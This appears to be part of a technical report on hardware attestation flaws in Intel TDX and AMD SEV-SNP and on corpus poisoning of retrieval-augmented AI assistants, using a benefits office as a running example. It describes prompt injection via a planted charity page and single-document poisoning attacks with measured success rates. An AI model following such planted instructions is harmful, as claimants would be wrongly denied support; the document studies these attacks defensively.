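Intel has invited cloud companies to look for flaws in TDX, and they have found serious ones. *Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel* (Hania, Villard and colleagues, 2024) describes a four-month review that examined 29 possible lines of attack and confirmed six vulnerabilities. Three broke TDX's central guarantee by letting an attacker either forge attestation data or take over the TDX Module completely.

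Google carried out a similar review with Intel in mid-2025. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) focused on newer features, including live migration, which moves a running virtual machine to another server. SecurityWeek reports that the review found five vulnerabilities and 35 lesser weaknesses. The worst, CVE-2025-30513, let the operator switch a virtual machine into debugging mode during migration and access everything in it. According to CRN's *Intel*, this could happen after the machine had completed attestation. Intel (2026) rated the set as high severity and released new firmware.

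| Published | Access needed | What the host could gain | What was affected | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024, review by Microsoft and Intel | Control of the host, for the worst flaws | Forged reports and takeover of the TDX Module | TDX version 1.5 | Intel fixed all six flaws |
| February 2026, review by Google and Intel | Control of the host, and a virtual machine that allows migration | The decrypted contents of the virtual machine, and the means to build a copy | Xeon processors with TDX | Intel patched all five flaws |
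| August 2026, six Intel advisories | Privileged control of the host | A way past attestation checks, restricted registers and decrypted memory | All Google Cloud virtual machines that use TDX | Google installed the new firmware on its servers |

*Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November Intel and AMD together disclosed more than 200 vulnerabilities, including critical flaws in Intel's TDX software, and that some of the fixes were still pending or unavailable.

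A customer could have avoided CVE-2025-30513 by refusing virtual machines that allow migration, since the attestation report shows this setting. The same precaution would not have stopped the worst forgery of 2024, because the attacker could also forge the setting to show migration as switched off.

Academics have published fewer attacks on TDX than on SEV-SNP, but this is weak evidence that TDX is safer. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to test whether Intel's equivalent of the Infinity Fabric had the same weakness, but gave up because Intel has not documented how it checks the configuration. They chose AMD partly because it publishes more of its code. Microsoft's review also left out MCHECK, the Intel firmware that verifies the security configuration, even though the components reviewed depend on it. In an earlier review, Google considered a malicious BIOS on TDX and found no weakness, but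 noted how much the missing specifications and source code limited the work.

### Patches, version numbers and revocation

A patch protects the office only if the cloud company installs it. Google Cloud's bulletins mostly tell customers that they don't need to do anything because Google has already updated its servers. This is probably true, but confidential computing is meant for customers who don't want to rely on such assurances.

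The firmware and microcode versions in the attestation report offer a way to check. AMD publishes the lowest version that contains each repair. For a current Zen 5 server chip of the "Turin" type, the office's policy could be to accept a report only if

firmware version ≥ 5 and microcode version ≥ 0x51

The number 0x51 is hexadecimal. The first condition excludes machines vulnerable to Fabricked, and the second excludes those vulnerable to StackWarp. Whenever AMD fixed another flaw, the office would raise the minimum.

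A dishonest host could keep the vulnerable firmware, or reinstall it later, but the report would show the old version number. In the Fabricked and Mior tests, a genuine Secure Processor issued the false reports, and the researchers had replaced the measurement but not the version number. An attacker who stole the signing key could write any version number into a report. But the key changes with each firmware update, so a key stolen from old firmware should not produce a valid signature for the new version.

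Version checks are incomplete because AMD doesn't publish every minimum version. Its advisory on StackWarp gives none for one of the four affected families of server processors. AMD published minimum versions for BreakFAST but removed them on 24 September 2026, and its revision note doesn't explain why. The firmware packages that repair BreakFAST also repair Fabricked, whose minimum versions AMD still lists, so a machine that meets those probably has both repairs. However, the office can no longer confirm this from AMD's table.

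Repairs also take time to reach machines. When Mior became widely known in mid-November, AMD had already released firmware for the Secure Processor but did not plan to give server makers the full platform update until December. Server makers then have to prepare their own BIOS packages, and cloud companies have to install them. A relying party that demanded every repair on the day of publication might have to shut down its service for weeks, while one that waited would be accepting reports from machines it knew might be vulnerable. During that time, the benefits office could reasonably keep answering general questions and have a person check every payment decision.

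Revocation blocks individual keys. If a chip's signing key leaks, the manufacturer can add its certificate to a public list of certificates that verifiers should refuse. This works well when someone discovers the leak, for example because the key has appeared online, and the verifier downloads the latest list. It doesn't protect against a stolen key if nobody has noticed the theft. For a flaw in a whole generation of processors, new firmware with new keys is a better remedy, because revocation would make verifiers reject every uncompromised machine along with the compromised ones.

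### Reports accepted before anyone knew

None of these remedies can make an old attestation report trustworthy. AMD launched the processor used in the Fabricked tests in October 2024 and released the fix in late November 2025. For more than 13 months, even the newest firmware was vulnerable, so no version check could have excluded the attack. The public did not learn of the flaw until April 2026.

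Suppose the assistant turned down a claimant in March 2025 and the office kept the attestation report with the file. The claimant appeals in summer 2026 and argues that somebody had tampered with the machine. How much the report helps the office depends on how much likelier a valid report is from an honest host than from a dishonest one:

strength of evidence = P(valid report, if the host was honest) / P(valid report, if the host cheated)

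In March 2025 the office would have thought the lower number was close to zero and the report was very strong evidence. But the forgery succeeded every time in the Fabricked tests. For a host that used it, the lower number is about 1, so the ratio is also about 1 and the report is almost no evidence of whether the host cheated. Installing the patch later doesn't change this, because the patched machine can't attest to its earlier state.

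The claimant would not have shown that anyone cheated. The attack requires a dishonest or compromised operator with considerable skill, and the flaw was not public at the time. But a lack of known victims is only mildly reassuring, because the virtual machine can't detect the attack and its logs may contain no trace of it.

The office would do better to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the hardware. If the caseworker's computer had saved the answer with the passage it quoted, an auditor could check that passage against the signed manifest for March 2025. The auditor could also run the question again on an archived copy of the corpus to see whether the search should have found something else. A rates reply signed by the ministry would also remain valid. These checks would help far more in the appeal than the attestation report, but only if the office had kept the necessary records.

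### Separate bugs or a flawed design

AMD treats the attacks as exploiting separate faults that updates can fix. Its advisories attribute Fabricked to a missing check in firmware, BreakFAST to missing locks on certain settings, and StackWarp to inadequate access controls. AMD accepted that SEV-SNP should withstand BreakFAST and Staleus. It has issued or scheduled fixes for older processors as well as the latest generation.

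The ETH Zurich researchers believe the problem lies in the underlying design. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* argues that AMD designed the Infinity Fabric for speed and flexibility when everyone trusted the BIOS and the hypervisor. Under confidential computing, both are untrusted, but they can still reconfigure the fabric. Its settings are spread over dozens of components that affect one another, and the researchers consider them too complex to test exhaustively or verify formally. They call for rethinking such interconnects "from the ground up".

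Mior is good evidence for their view that these flaws are not isolated mistakes. The researchers say it is unrelated to Fabricked and its repair, even though both attacks corrupt the same table during start-up. RMPocalypse had also corrupted that table. If the flaws were isolated, one would expect the repairs to have made this part of the system noticeably harder to break.

There are reasons to interpret these attacks cautiously. The same group discovered all of them, and researchers who have learned to find one kind of flaw in a product tend to find more. The publication dates also exaggerate the pace, because the group reported Fabricked, BreakFAST and Staleus to AMD within about two months in 2025. So far, AMD has addressed the flaws with updates, without replacing any chips. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether that will continue, since Schlüter and colleagues could not determine whether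 one of the two causes of Fabricked lies in the hardware.

The two views make fairly little practical difference to the benefits office. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers published six attacks that let a host change data inside an SEV-SNP virtual machine, counting RMPocalypse and leaving out Skyfall. Even if all six were isolated bugs, the office should expect more. A valid, up-to-date report is good evidence that an operator who knows only the published attacks hasn't tampered with the virtual machine, but it is much weaker evidence if the operator has found a new flaw and kept it secret.

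## Attacks on attestation with physical access to the server

Someone who can open the server and reach its memory modules can break premise 6 without a firmware bug. Between September 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module. All four exploit compromises that Intel and AMD made so that TEEs could protect the large memories of servers.

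### What server TEEs gave up

Intel built the first version of SGX for personal computers. It encrypted protected data before the data left the processor, and it could detect whether anyone had altered the data in memory or replaced it with an older copy. Detecting older copies provides memory freshness, the assurance that the processor reads back what it last wrote.

Encryption alone doesn't show whether the data in memory is current. Suppose the benefits office's assistant replaces last year's savings limit of $10,000 in its memory with this year's $16,000, and an attacker then restores the old encrypted bytes. They decrypt correctly because the same processor encrypted them with the same key, and nothing in them shows that the $10,000 limit is out of date.

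Early SGX solved this with counters. Each write to protected memory raised a counter, and a tree of further counters protected the first ones. The top of the tree stayed inside the processor, where an interposer can't reach it. Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, explain why Intel dropped the tree when it brought SGX to large servers. Each extra level covers eight times as much memory, but checking it takes another memory access. According to Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, the change was meant to increase encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte, a factor of 2,048. Since

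8³ = 512 and 8⁴ = 4,096

the old design would have needed four more levels. Without the tree, encryption adds only a small delay to each memory access. In exchange, the server version lost its protection against hardware attacks that alter or replay memory, although Johnson and colleagues describe other checks that still stop software from doing so.

Server processors also encrypt in a less varied way. In simplified form, the two methods are:

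SGX on personal computers: encrypted data = E(key, address, counter, data)

Server TEEs: encrypted data = E(key, address, data)

The counter makes the same value look different each time the processor writes it. Without the counter, the same value at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes. An observer can't decrypt them directly but can notice when a value recurs, which is sometimes enough to work out a secret key. In their paper, which Intel first published in 2021, Johnson and colleagues acknowledged that the server method keeps data secret only from someone who sees the encrypted text once, not from someone who watches it change.

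### What the four attacks obtained

WireTap and Battering RAM affected servers with DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail and DDRop affected servers with the newer DDR5. In each case the attacker also controlled the server's software, as a dishonest operator would.

| Attack | Equipment cost | Hardware affected | What the attacker obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | Under $1,000 | SGX with DDR4 | Reading: a signing key. Forging: SGX reports |
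| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Under €50 | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Reading and changing protected memory |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Under $1,000 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Reading: Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a program in an AMD virtual machine. Forging: SGX and TDX reports |
| DDRop, September 2026 | $159 in parts | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Changing: protected virtual machines on Intel and AMD. Reading and forging: shown on TDX |

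WireTap and TEE.fail only observed memory, which worked because the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same value. Battering RAM and DDRop interfered with memory and exploited the lack of protection against altered or old data. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, said an attacker could carry it out without leaving a trace.

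Before TEE.fail, researchers had estimated that such equipment cost around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts. They took an attestation key from an Intel machine with the status "UpToDate", the best rating Intel's checks give. Requiring a minimum firmware version would not have excluded this machine, because it already had every update.

With the stolen key, Chuang and colleagues could sign a TDX report for any computer, including one with no TEE. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at the highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an assessment by an engineer at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs. The assessment puts the attack time at about 15 minutes, compared with up to 45 for WireTap.

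Chuang and colleagues then tested AI workloads on dstack, the open software for confidential virtual machines that zkSecurity had audited. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as if it were their own. Two applications, one a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without TEE protection. Once the processor's report is false, there is no evidence that the measured code meant to check the GPU ever ran. At the benefits office, the operator could run the assistant on an ordinary server, present two valid-looking reports, and change the savings passage, the search index or the answer.

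DDRop's interposer changes what the memory holds and runs at full speed, whereas earlier DDR5 devices had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice. De Meulemeester and colleagues say an attacker can install it in minutes and needs no further physical access. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), it was the first interposer attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system; earlier ones had only read data. On TDX, the researchers could start a modified virtual machine and obtain a genuinely signed report with the measurement of a trusted one. The $159 figure excludes research and assembly costs, but the team published its designs, so later attackers could skip much of that work.

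These were all demonstrations by researchers. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail in a real attack.

### The dispute over what TEEs promise

Intel and AMD accept that such attacks work but say their products were never meant to stop them. Intel (2025) responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by pointing to its 2021 paper and did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. In the same statement, eleven months before DDRop, Intel said a replay attack suggested by the security company Fortanix was also out of scope. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel extended this position to DDR5 servers.

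AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD planned no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD responds the same way to a method that researchers from the Battering RAM team helped report.

Chuang and colleagues reply that many services use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator, but chip makers rely on that operator to keep attackers away from the machine. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes a TEE as a way to separate who runs the chip, who secures it, and who controls the data. If the company running the chip can defeat its security with a cheap circuit board, that separation depends on the company's honesty.

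Marketing has made the disagreement worse. Dan Goodin's Ars Technica article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reports that Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all promote TEEs for servers at the edge of a network, often in remote places where physical access is a leading threat. HD Moore, a veteran security researcher, told Goodin it was surprising to see Intel and AMD exclude physical access "when it's the entire point". Even the Intel paper that sets out the exclusion says most hardware owners would like to tell customers that they don't have to trust the owners.

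The chip makers published these limits before the attacks, so a careful buyer could have known about them. Intel advises relying parties to understand the physical protection of the machines they trust, but they can't do that from a standard TDX report alone, because it doesn't show where the machine is or who can open it. The chip makers have a good defence against complaints from a customer who trusts the data centre's guards and wants protection from a hacked hypervisor, but a much weaker one where someone advertises the report as a replacement for trusting the operator.

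### A cloud, a rented server and a customer's own device

In a large cloud, the chip makers' assumption is fairly reasonable. The Ritual engineer says Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control. An attacker would probably need a dishonest technician, tampered parts from a supplier or a legal order, all of which De Meulemeester and colleagues list. An insider might well decide that changing one answer about housing support isn't worth the risk, but could have more reason to attack a system that decides payments for a whole country.

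But the guards protect only the machines inside the building. A dishonest supplier could buy an Intel server, extract its key at home and use the key to sign reports for an assistant running anywhere. If the benefits office rents the machine directly from the cloud company, it has a contract and an account that identify the operator. If it instead buys the assistant from a supplier who promises to use that cloud, an ordinary TDX report can't show whether the supplier kept the promise.

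The same problem arises with a server rented from a smaller host. OVH and OpenMetal, for example, offer whole servers with TDX. Even if their buildings are secure, a verifier without evidence of who controls the hardware cannot distinguish a report from one of these servers from one made on a server that an attacker physically controls.

With an edge device, the risk of physical attack depends on who relies on the attestation report. If the benefits office keeps the assistant on a server in its own locked room and uses it for its own decisions, it has little reason to tamper with the server, although it should still worry about burglars and visiting technicians. The risk is greater if the ministry installs the server at a private contractor that decides claims, and relies on attestation to confirm that the contractor uses the approved leaflets. The contractor can open the server's case at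 any time and may have a financial reason to refuse claims. Physical attacks are then the main threat, and an ordinary report is poor evidence that none has taken place.

### Proof that a server stands in a known data centre

One remedy is to add a statement from the company that runs the data centre. The Ritual engineer compared what the main providers offered in 2026:

| Service | Evidence of who holds the machine | Whose word it adds |
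|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | A certificate chain that starts from a Microsoft key | Microsoft's |
| Google Cloud, ordinary confidential virtual machine | No statement signed by Google | Nobody's |
| Google Confidential Space | A token signed by Google, for container-based programs only | Google's |
| Amazon Nitro | The attestation document, signed by Amazon | Amazon's, for the isolation as well as the location |
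| OVH and OpenMetal | No statement signed by the host | Nobody's |

Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines along with signed measurements, so a customer can confirm which firmware started. However, anyone can run the same firmware on a TDX machine elsewhere and get matching measurements. Google was reportedly working on a way to tie attestation reports to its own servers.

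Intel has designed a more general solution, the Platform Ownership Endorsement. The operator signs a statement that it controls the machine with a particular identifier, and the verifier compares that identifier with the one in the attestation report. Any data centre could sign such statements, so smaller hosts could benefit most. If a machine's key leaks, a factory reset gives the machine a new identifier, and the old endorsement no longer applies to it. At the time of the assessment, Intel had not released the necessary tools, and nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD's SEV-SNP.

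Proof of Cloud is for operators that can't or won't sign. In the only version then in use, human witnesses confirm that a particular machine is in a particular provider's possession, so the relying party trusts the witnesses instead of the operator's signature. The witnesses have to inspect each processor, which would be slow for a large cloud. The project's planned public register could not yet be searched.

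A location proof would stop the supplier who stole a key from a server at home, because that server's identifier would not match any machine in the data centre. It would not detect an interposer that a technician had attached inside the building. The office would therefore again have to trust the cloud company, including its guards, staff and purchasing.

A location proof also doesn't prevent the company from complying with a secret legal order. In 2023 the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which it uses to demand records and can use to forbid the recipient from telling the customer. Because the demands are for records, they threaten the secrecy of claimants' details more directly than the accuracy of the savings limit.

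### Lists of approved chips

A stricter check accepts reports only from specific processors known to be in a safe place. Current TDX and SEV-SNP reports identify the chip, unlike the SGX reports that Foreshadow let attackers forge. A report signed with a key taken from an unlisted server would therefore fail the check, even if that server's firmware were up to date.

The office would also have to trust whoever inspected the machines and keeps the list. For one dedicated server, the office's own staff could visit the data centre, note the identifier and check the seals on the case. This is much harder in a large cloud, which may move a virtual machine to another server or replace a broken processor overnight. If the list isn't updated promptly after each change, the assistant stops working.

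The list also has to stay accurate after the inspection. DDRop needs only one short visit, so an approved processor can become unsafe while its identifier stays the same. Seals and visitor records would help, but attestation doesn't cover them.

According to the Ritual engineer, every blockchain network that published a response to WireTap or TEE.fail either already restricted who could run its machines or added restrictions afterwards, rather than accepting anyone with a valid attestation report.

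### Reports from two vendors' hardware

The office could also run the assistant on an Intel machine and an AMD machine and compare the results. This adds a second chip maker's attestation, but it adds little protection if the same operator has physical access to both machines, because interposers work against both vendors' chips. TEE.fail also shows that two vendors' reports for a single machine can fail together. Once the Intel report was forged, nothing tied the NVIDIA report to the right computer.

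Using two vendors is more useful if there are also two independent operators. If one operator changes the savings limit to $1,600 and the other is honest, the answers will differ and a person can investigate. The Ritual engineer notes that integrity improves with each additional operator, since a single honest one can expose a discrepancy. The office would need to trust only that at least one of the two is honest, which is a weaker assumption than trusting a particular operator.

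Rounding differences between the machines could change an answer's wording or the order of two closely matched passages, so the office should compare the retrieved passages and tool results as well as the final text. Staff would have to examine some false alarms. Both operators would also need identical copies of the approved corpus.

This arrangement weakens secrecy because both operators' machines process the claimant's savings and address, and a physical attack on either machine could expose this information. The office might therefore use two operators for general questions without personal details, and keep individual claims on one machine in a well-guarded building.

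### New memory encryption

A new hardware design could restore the missing protection, which the other remedies work around. Intel has told the TEE.fail researchers that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption in existing processors. Chuang and colleagues therefore expect interposer attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future, and they call for research into encryption that covers large memories without giving up the older guarantees.

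Intel offers a stronger mode, cryptographic integrity, on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, and recommends it as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that it would also stop DDRop from switching someone else's virtual machine into debugging mode. But they could still forge the launch measurement of a virtual machine they had started themselves, which is what a dishonest operator would need to do to pass off a tampered assistant as the approved one.

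Better encryption would not require the office to trust anyone new, because it already trusts the chip maker. Where the contractor keeps the ministry's server on its own premises, better encryption has a large advantage over a location proof, which would only confirm that the machine is held by the party the ministry doesn't trust. The ministry would have to buy new processors to get this encryption, and until suitable ones exist, it should keep the server in a building the contractor doesn't control.

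## Documents that are intact and still false

In the seventh incident at the benefits office, the first six premises all hold, but the official responsible for approvals has signed a passage that gives the savings limit as $1,600 instead of $16,000. The attestation report is valid, and the manifest lists the passage. The search ranks it first and the model quotes it accurately, so the assistant wrongly turns down the claimant with $12,000 in savings.

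An intact document can be false even if no official was corrupt and no key was stolen. Researchers at Gothenburg University in Sweden invented an eye disease called bixonimania and published fake papers about it online. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot then presented the disease as real, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026). Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* cites the project as evidence that these systems can treat obviously wrong information as true.

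In another experiment, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a web page that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters, based on a championship that doesn't exist. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the claim (eDiscovery Today, *He Set Out to Fool*, 2026). The fake papers and the web page had not been altered since publication, so a signature or hash check would have passed.

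A genuine page can also contain a prompt injection (hidden instructions for the model). A language model receives its developer's instructions, the question and the retrieved passages as one text, and it may follow an instruction in a passage as if the developer had written it. Suppose the office adds pages from a housing charity to its corpus, and a volunteer at the charity has inserted a line telling AI systems to say that nobody with savings qualifies. The page comes from the charity's website, and the office signs an exact copy. The model might then tell the claimant that they don't qualify, even though the same prompt contains the ministry's correct passage.

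In their draft framework from MITRE, Spina and colleagues list prompt injection and training data poisoning among techniques that "fall outside the scope of infrastructure attestation". The framework does include a hash of the guardrail settings, such as the system prompt and the filter rules. The office could therefore confirm that its filter was using the approved rules, but not that those rules would catch the volunteer's sentence.

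### How much a few bad passages can do

Corpus poisoning means planting text in a corpus to change a system's answers. In the best-known early attack, PoisonedRAG, the attacker knew each question in advance and planted five passages for it. The system then gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the targeted questions in a standard collection, according to Xu and colleagues. Many systems copy only about five passages into the prompt, so the model might see only the planted ones.

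More recent attacks need only one planted document. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) planted one per question in two collections. The document reached the top ten search results for 84.6% and 81.3% of the questions, and the model gave the planted answer to 57.5% and 54.8%. A large corpus offered little protection, since a search engine looks for the few passages closest to a question, however many others there are. In a sample from a Wikipedia collection of 21 million passages, planted documents made up 0.016% of the text but reached the top ten 74.2% of the time.

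*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, August 2026) compared several kinds of planted text on eight models. The attacker could add one document of up to 100 words and knew the question and its correct answer, but couldn't see the model, the search engine or the rest of the corpus. The researchers took 100 questions from each of three collections, using only those the system had answered correctly before the attack. The table gives the share of responses that contained the attacker's answer, as a range across the three collections, for the four models the researchers class as frontier.

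| Model | Plain false claim | False claim presented as an update | Explicit denial of the right answer | Instruction-style text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25–44% | 36–57% | 41–61% | 36–59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40–66% | 80–91% | 62–77% | 91–99% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30–46% | 69–91% | 31–44% | 53–57% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 35–49% | 46–60% | 48–60% | 34–43% |

Newer models were not reliably safer. GPT-5.2 followed instruction-style text far more often than the older GPT-4o. GPT-5.5 resisted that text better than GPT-5.2, but it usually accepted a false claim presented as an update. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a model can reject a claim that contradicts what it learned in training, but has more trouble judging whether a fact has changed since then. This is a serious weakness for a benefits office, because savings limits do change, and a false notice of a new limit looks just like a true one.

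These rates may be somewhat too high. The researchers counted any response that contained the wrong answer, so a model that mentioned it only to reject it would still have counted as fooled. The attacks also targeted particular questions, and the rates don't show how much one bad document would affect a system's answers to other questions.

*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) describes an attack that requires the same search to retrieve two planted documents. Its success rate ranged from 46.7% with GPT-5.3 to 93.3% with Llama 4. The document carrying the harmful content had no effect on any model on its own.

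### Signing documents like software

All of these attacks require an outsider to get text into the corpus. A signed manifest would keep an outsider's web page out, just as many software companies reject outside components that lack a valid signature.

*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) describes a defence for government retrieval systems whose first layer blocks every document that lacks a valid signature. Patil points out that an insider with a signing key can change a figure and sign the result. A system that checks only signatures does no better against that insider than one with no defence.

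Many existing filters would miss the change as well, because they look for passages with unusual vectors. Some embedding models compute a passage's vector by averaging one vector for each of its n tokens. If the changed number takes up t tokens, Patil argues, the passage's vector can move by at most

(t / n) × B

where B is the largest change in any single token's vector. In a passage of 200 tokens, changing a two-token number could move the vector by no more than 1% of B. The size of the change in dollars does not appear in the formula at all.

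The proof assumes that the other tokens' vectors stay the same, but in most modern models each token's vector also depends on the words around it. The measurements still support the conclusion. Patil altered figures in 174 pairs of passages, and the average cosine similarity between the original and the altered version was 0.9989 with one embedding model and 0.9979 with another. Raising a tax deduction from $22,500 to $72,500 gave a similarity of 0.9998.

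RAGShield therefore compares the figures themselves:

1. A program finds each figure in a new document and works out what it refers to. For the office's leaflet, the result might be "savings limit, housing support, 16,000, dollars".
2. It looks up the same item in a registry of figures from other documents.
3. If more than 80% of the other sources agree, it marks the figure as verified. If none agree, it marks the figure as suspicious and gives the model a passage with the agreed value instead.
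4. It also flags a figure that changes outside the agency's usual season for announcements.

Patil tested RAGShield on 2,742 passages from five IRS tax publications. It caught all 430 altered figures, while a vector-based filter let through 351, or 82%. In a small test of complete answers, a language model without RAGShield repeated the false figure in all eight cases. With RAGShield, it gave the right figure in seven of the eight. The checks add about 8 milliseconds to each question.

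The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because Patil altered only figures that appeared in at least two places, which made up 86 of the registry's 199 distinct items. The test left out the other 57%, for which RAGShield would have had nothing to compare. The test for false alarms used 100 general passages with no government figures, so it couldn't show how often the system would block a correct leaflet. A genuine new savings limit, for example, would differ from the figure in every older leaflet, and the office would depend on the calendar check to resolve the conflict.

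Patil also simulated an attacker who knew how RAGShield worked. Of 139 attempts, 43 (30.9%) got through, all because the program failed to recognise a figure written in an unusual form. Patil argues that such forms also make it harder for the language model to use the figure. That may be true of small models, but a strong model can probably read most of these forms.

Insiders also remain a problem, because the method assumes that most sources for a figure are correct. In a test with three sources for each figure, RAGShield caught 83.3% of altered figures when all three sources were correct, but only 45.8% when the attacker had already corrupted all three. At the benefits office, RAGShield would probably catch the false $1,600 limit if several other leaflets still gave it as $16,000. But an official who approves every leaflet could change them all in the month when new limits normally appear.

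RAGShield could confirm an honest mistake. Patil treats two publications as independent if a figure reached them by different routes, even if both repeat the same original decision. If the ministry dropped a zero in its announcement, every leaflet would repeat the error, and the system would mark $1,600 as verified.

### Where the comparison with software fails

A reproducible build lets anyone check that a program matches its source code without judging whether the program is any good. An auditor can likewise compare the office's leaflet with the ministry's original, but a match shows only that the office copied the original correctly. The auditor has no equivalent of source code for checking the claim that the limit is $16,000.

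The regulation behind the leaflet sets the savings limit, so someone can settle what the limit is by reading it, though exceptions and unclear wording may still cause disputes. The nurse who asked about the highest safe dose of a drug can't settle the question that way. The answer depends on clinical evidence, which can be incomplete and can change, and a guideline only summarizes what experts concluded from that evidence.

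An expert can often find a fault in a program by reading its source code, but can't tell from the leaflet alone that $1,600 is wrong, because the sentence would read the same if the figure were correct.

The comparison works better for what happens after someone finds an error. Xu and colleagues found four defences for protecting the collection itself. Two record where documents came from, and two trace a bad answer to the passages responsible. If the office had kept such records, it could find out who signed the $1,600 passage and which answers had used it, then reopen those claims. This resembles a product recall, and for many families it would matter more than any check made at the time.

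### Attesting that the corpus passed a check

Supporters of attestation can reasonably reply that the office could run a fact-checking program inside the TEE on every passage and include the verdict in the attestation report next to the manifest's root. The relying party would then know that the corpus was unaltered and had passed a check for false statements.

Jin and colleagues' proof-of-guardrail system is the closest working example. It guards against developers who advertise a safety check and then skip it or quietly weaken it. Besides a content-safety filter, the team ran Loki, an open-source fact-checker that picks out the claims in a response and searches the web for evidence. Each check took an average of 20.4 seconds inside the TEE, 28% longer than the 16.0 seconds it took outside. The TEE server cost $0.192 an hour, about 18 times as much as an ordinary one that could run the same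 agent, mainly because the TEE had to hold everything in memory.

At that speed, the office could check its 1,024 passages in just under six hours, which would be acceptable for a monthly release. Accuracy is a bigger concern. In the team's tests, Loki caught 81% of the false examples but also rejected 39% of the true ones. Suppose 10 of the office's passages are false and Loki does equally well on leaflets:

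false passages that pass: 10 × 0.19 ≈ 2

true passages that pass: 1,014 × 0.61 ≈ 619

The check would lower the chance that a passage is false from about 1% to about 0.3% among those that pass, but the office's staff would have to go through about 400 rejected passages to find the eight false ones.

The check would do worse against someone trying to beat it. Outsiders can verify the measurement only if the guardrail's code is public, so a dishonest developer can study the code and look for harmful text that passes. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news service that shows a valid proof but still misleads its users. They add that a flaw in the measured program might let the unmeasured agent bypass the guardrail completely, and they warn developers not to advertise the system as "proof-of-safety".

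Attestation therefore certifies that a check ran, and the office has to trust the check instead of the passages, accepting its error rate and the evidence it relies on. Loki, for example, searches the web, where it might find the papers on bixonimania, and a check like RAGShield's depends on its registry. The choice of checker also matters, because the screen for changed facts that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested did worse than random guessing.

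An attested check is still much better than a supplier's promise. The supplier can't skip it without changing the measurement, and outsiders can test the exact version in use and publish its error rate, as they can for a model with a known hash. Jin and colleagues recommend that users insist on guardrails that researchers have tested and regard as best practice, since most people can't judge a guardrail from its code. For the office's leaflets, a comparison of figures seems better than a general fact-checker because it is fast and returns the same result every time.

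### Limiting the influence of any few passages

Another group of defences accepts that some bad passages will get through and tries to limit the damage. RobustRAG divides the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and then takes a vote. An instruction hidden in one passage can affect only its own group's answer. If each of k passages forms its own group and every honest passage leads to the right answer, the vote comes out right as long as the number of bad passages f satisfies

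f < k / 2

With five passages, three good ones would outweigh two bad ones. For some questions, RobustRAG can also guarantee a correct answer whatever the attacker writes, as long as the number of bad passages stays within a set limit. Xu and colleagues report that it could give this guarantee for 69 to 71% of the questions in a multiple-choice test, but for only 31 to 38% when the model had to write its own answers.

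Related methods differ in how they combine the evidence. ReliabilityRAG looks for a majority of passages that are consistent with one another. RA-RAG gives more weight to sources it rates as reliable. SDAG limits how much the model can connect retrieved documents with one another as it reads. Xu and colleagues caution that methods that combine passages often assume that only a minority of them are malicious.

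Zhurekbay and colleagues tested five defences against five single-document attacks. The table shows how often the attacker's answer still appeared, as a range across the attacks and the three question sets.

| Defence | How it works | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40–99% | 34–60% |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the question before the search | 34–99% | 28–54% |
| TrustRAG | Removes passages that conflict with the others or with the model's knowledge | 32–87% | 17–45% |
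| InstructRAG | Tells the model to read the passages critically | 13–37% | 4–28% |
| RobustRAG | Takes a vote among separate answers | 8–37% | 3–17% |
| AstuteRAG | Has the model compare the passages with its own knowledge | 4–12% | 26–62% |

RobustRAG was the most consistent. With it, the attacker's answer appeared in at most 44% of responses from each of the six models tested. AstuteRAG worked extremely well with GPT-5.2 but did almost nothing for DeepSeek-V4-flash. The test may have favoured AstuteRAG, because the questions covered general knowledge that a model could have learned in training, unlike a savings limit that the ministry set last month.

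A low rate doesn't mean the answers were right. A system that refused every question would score 0%, so a buyer should also ask how many questions a system still answers correctly with the defence on.

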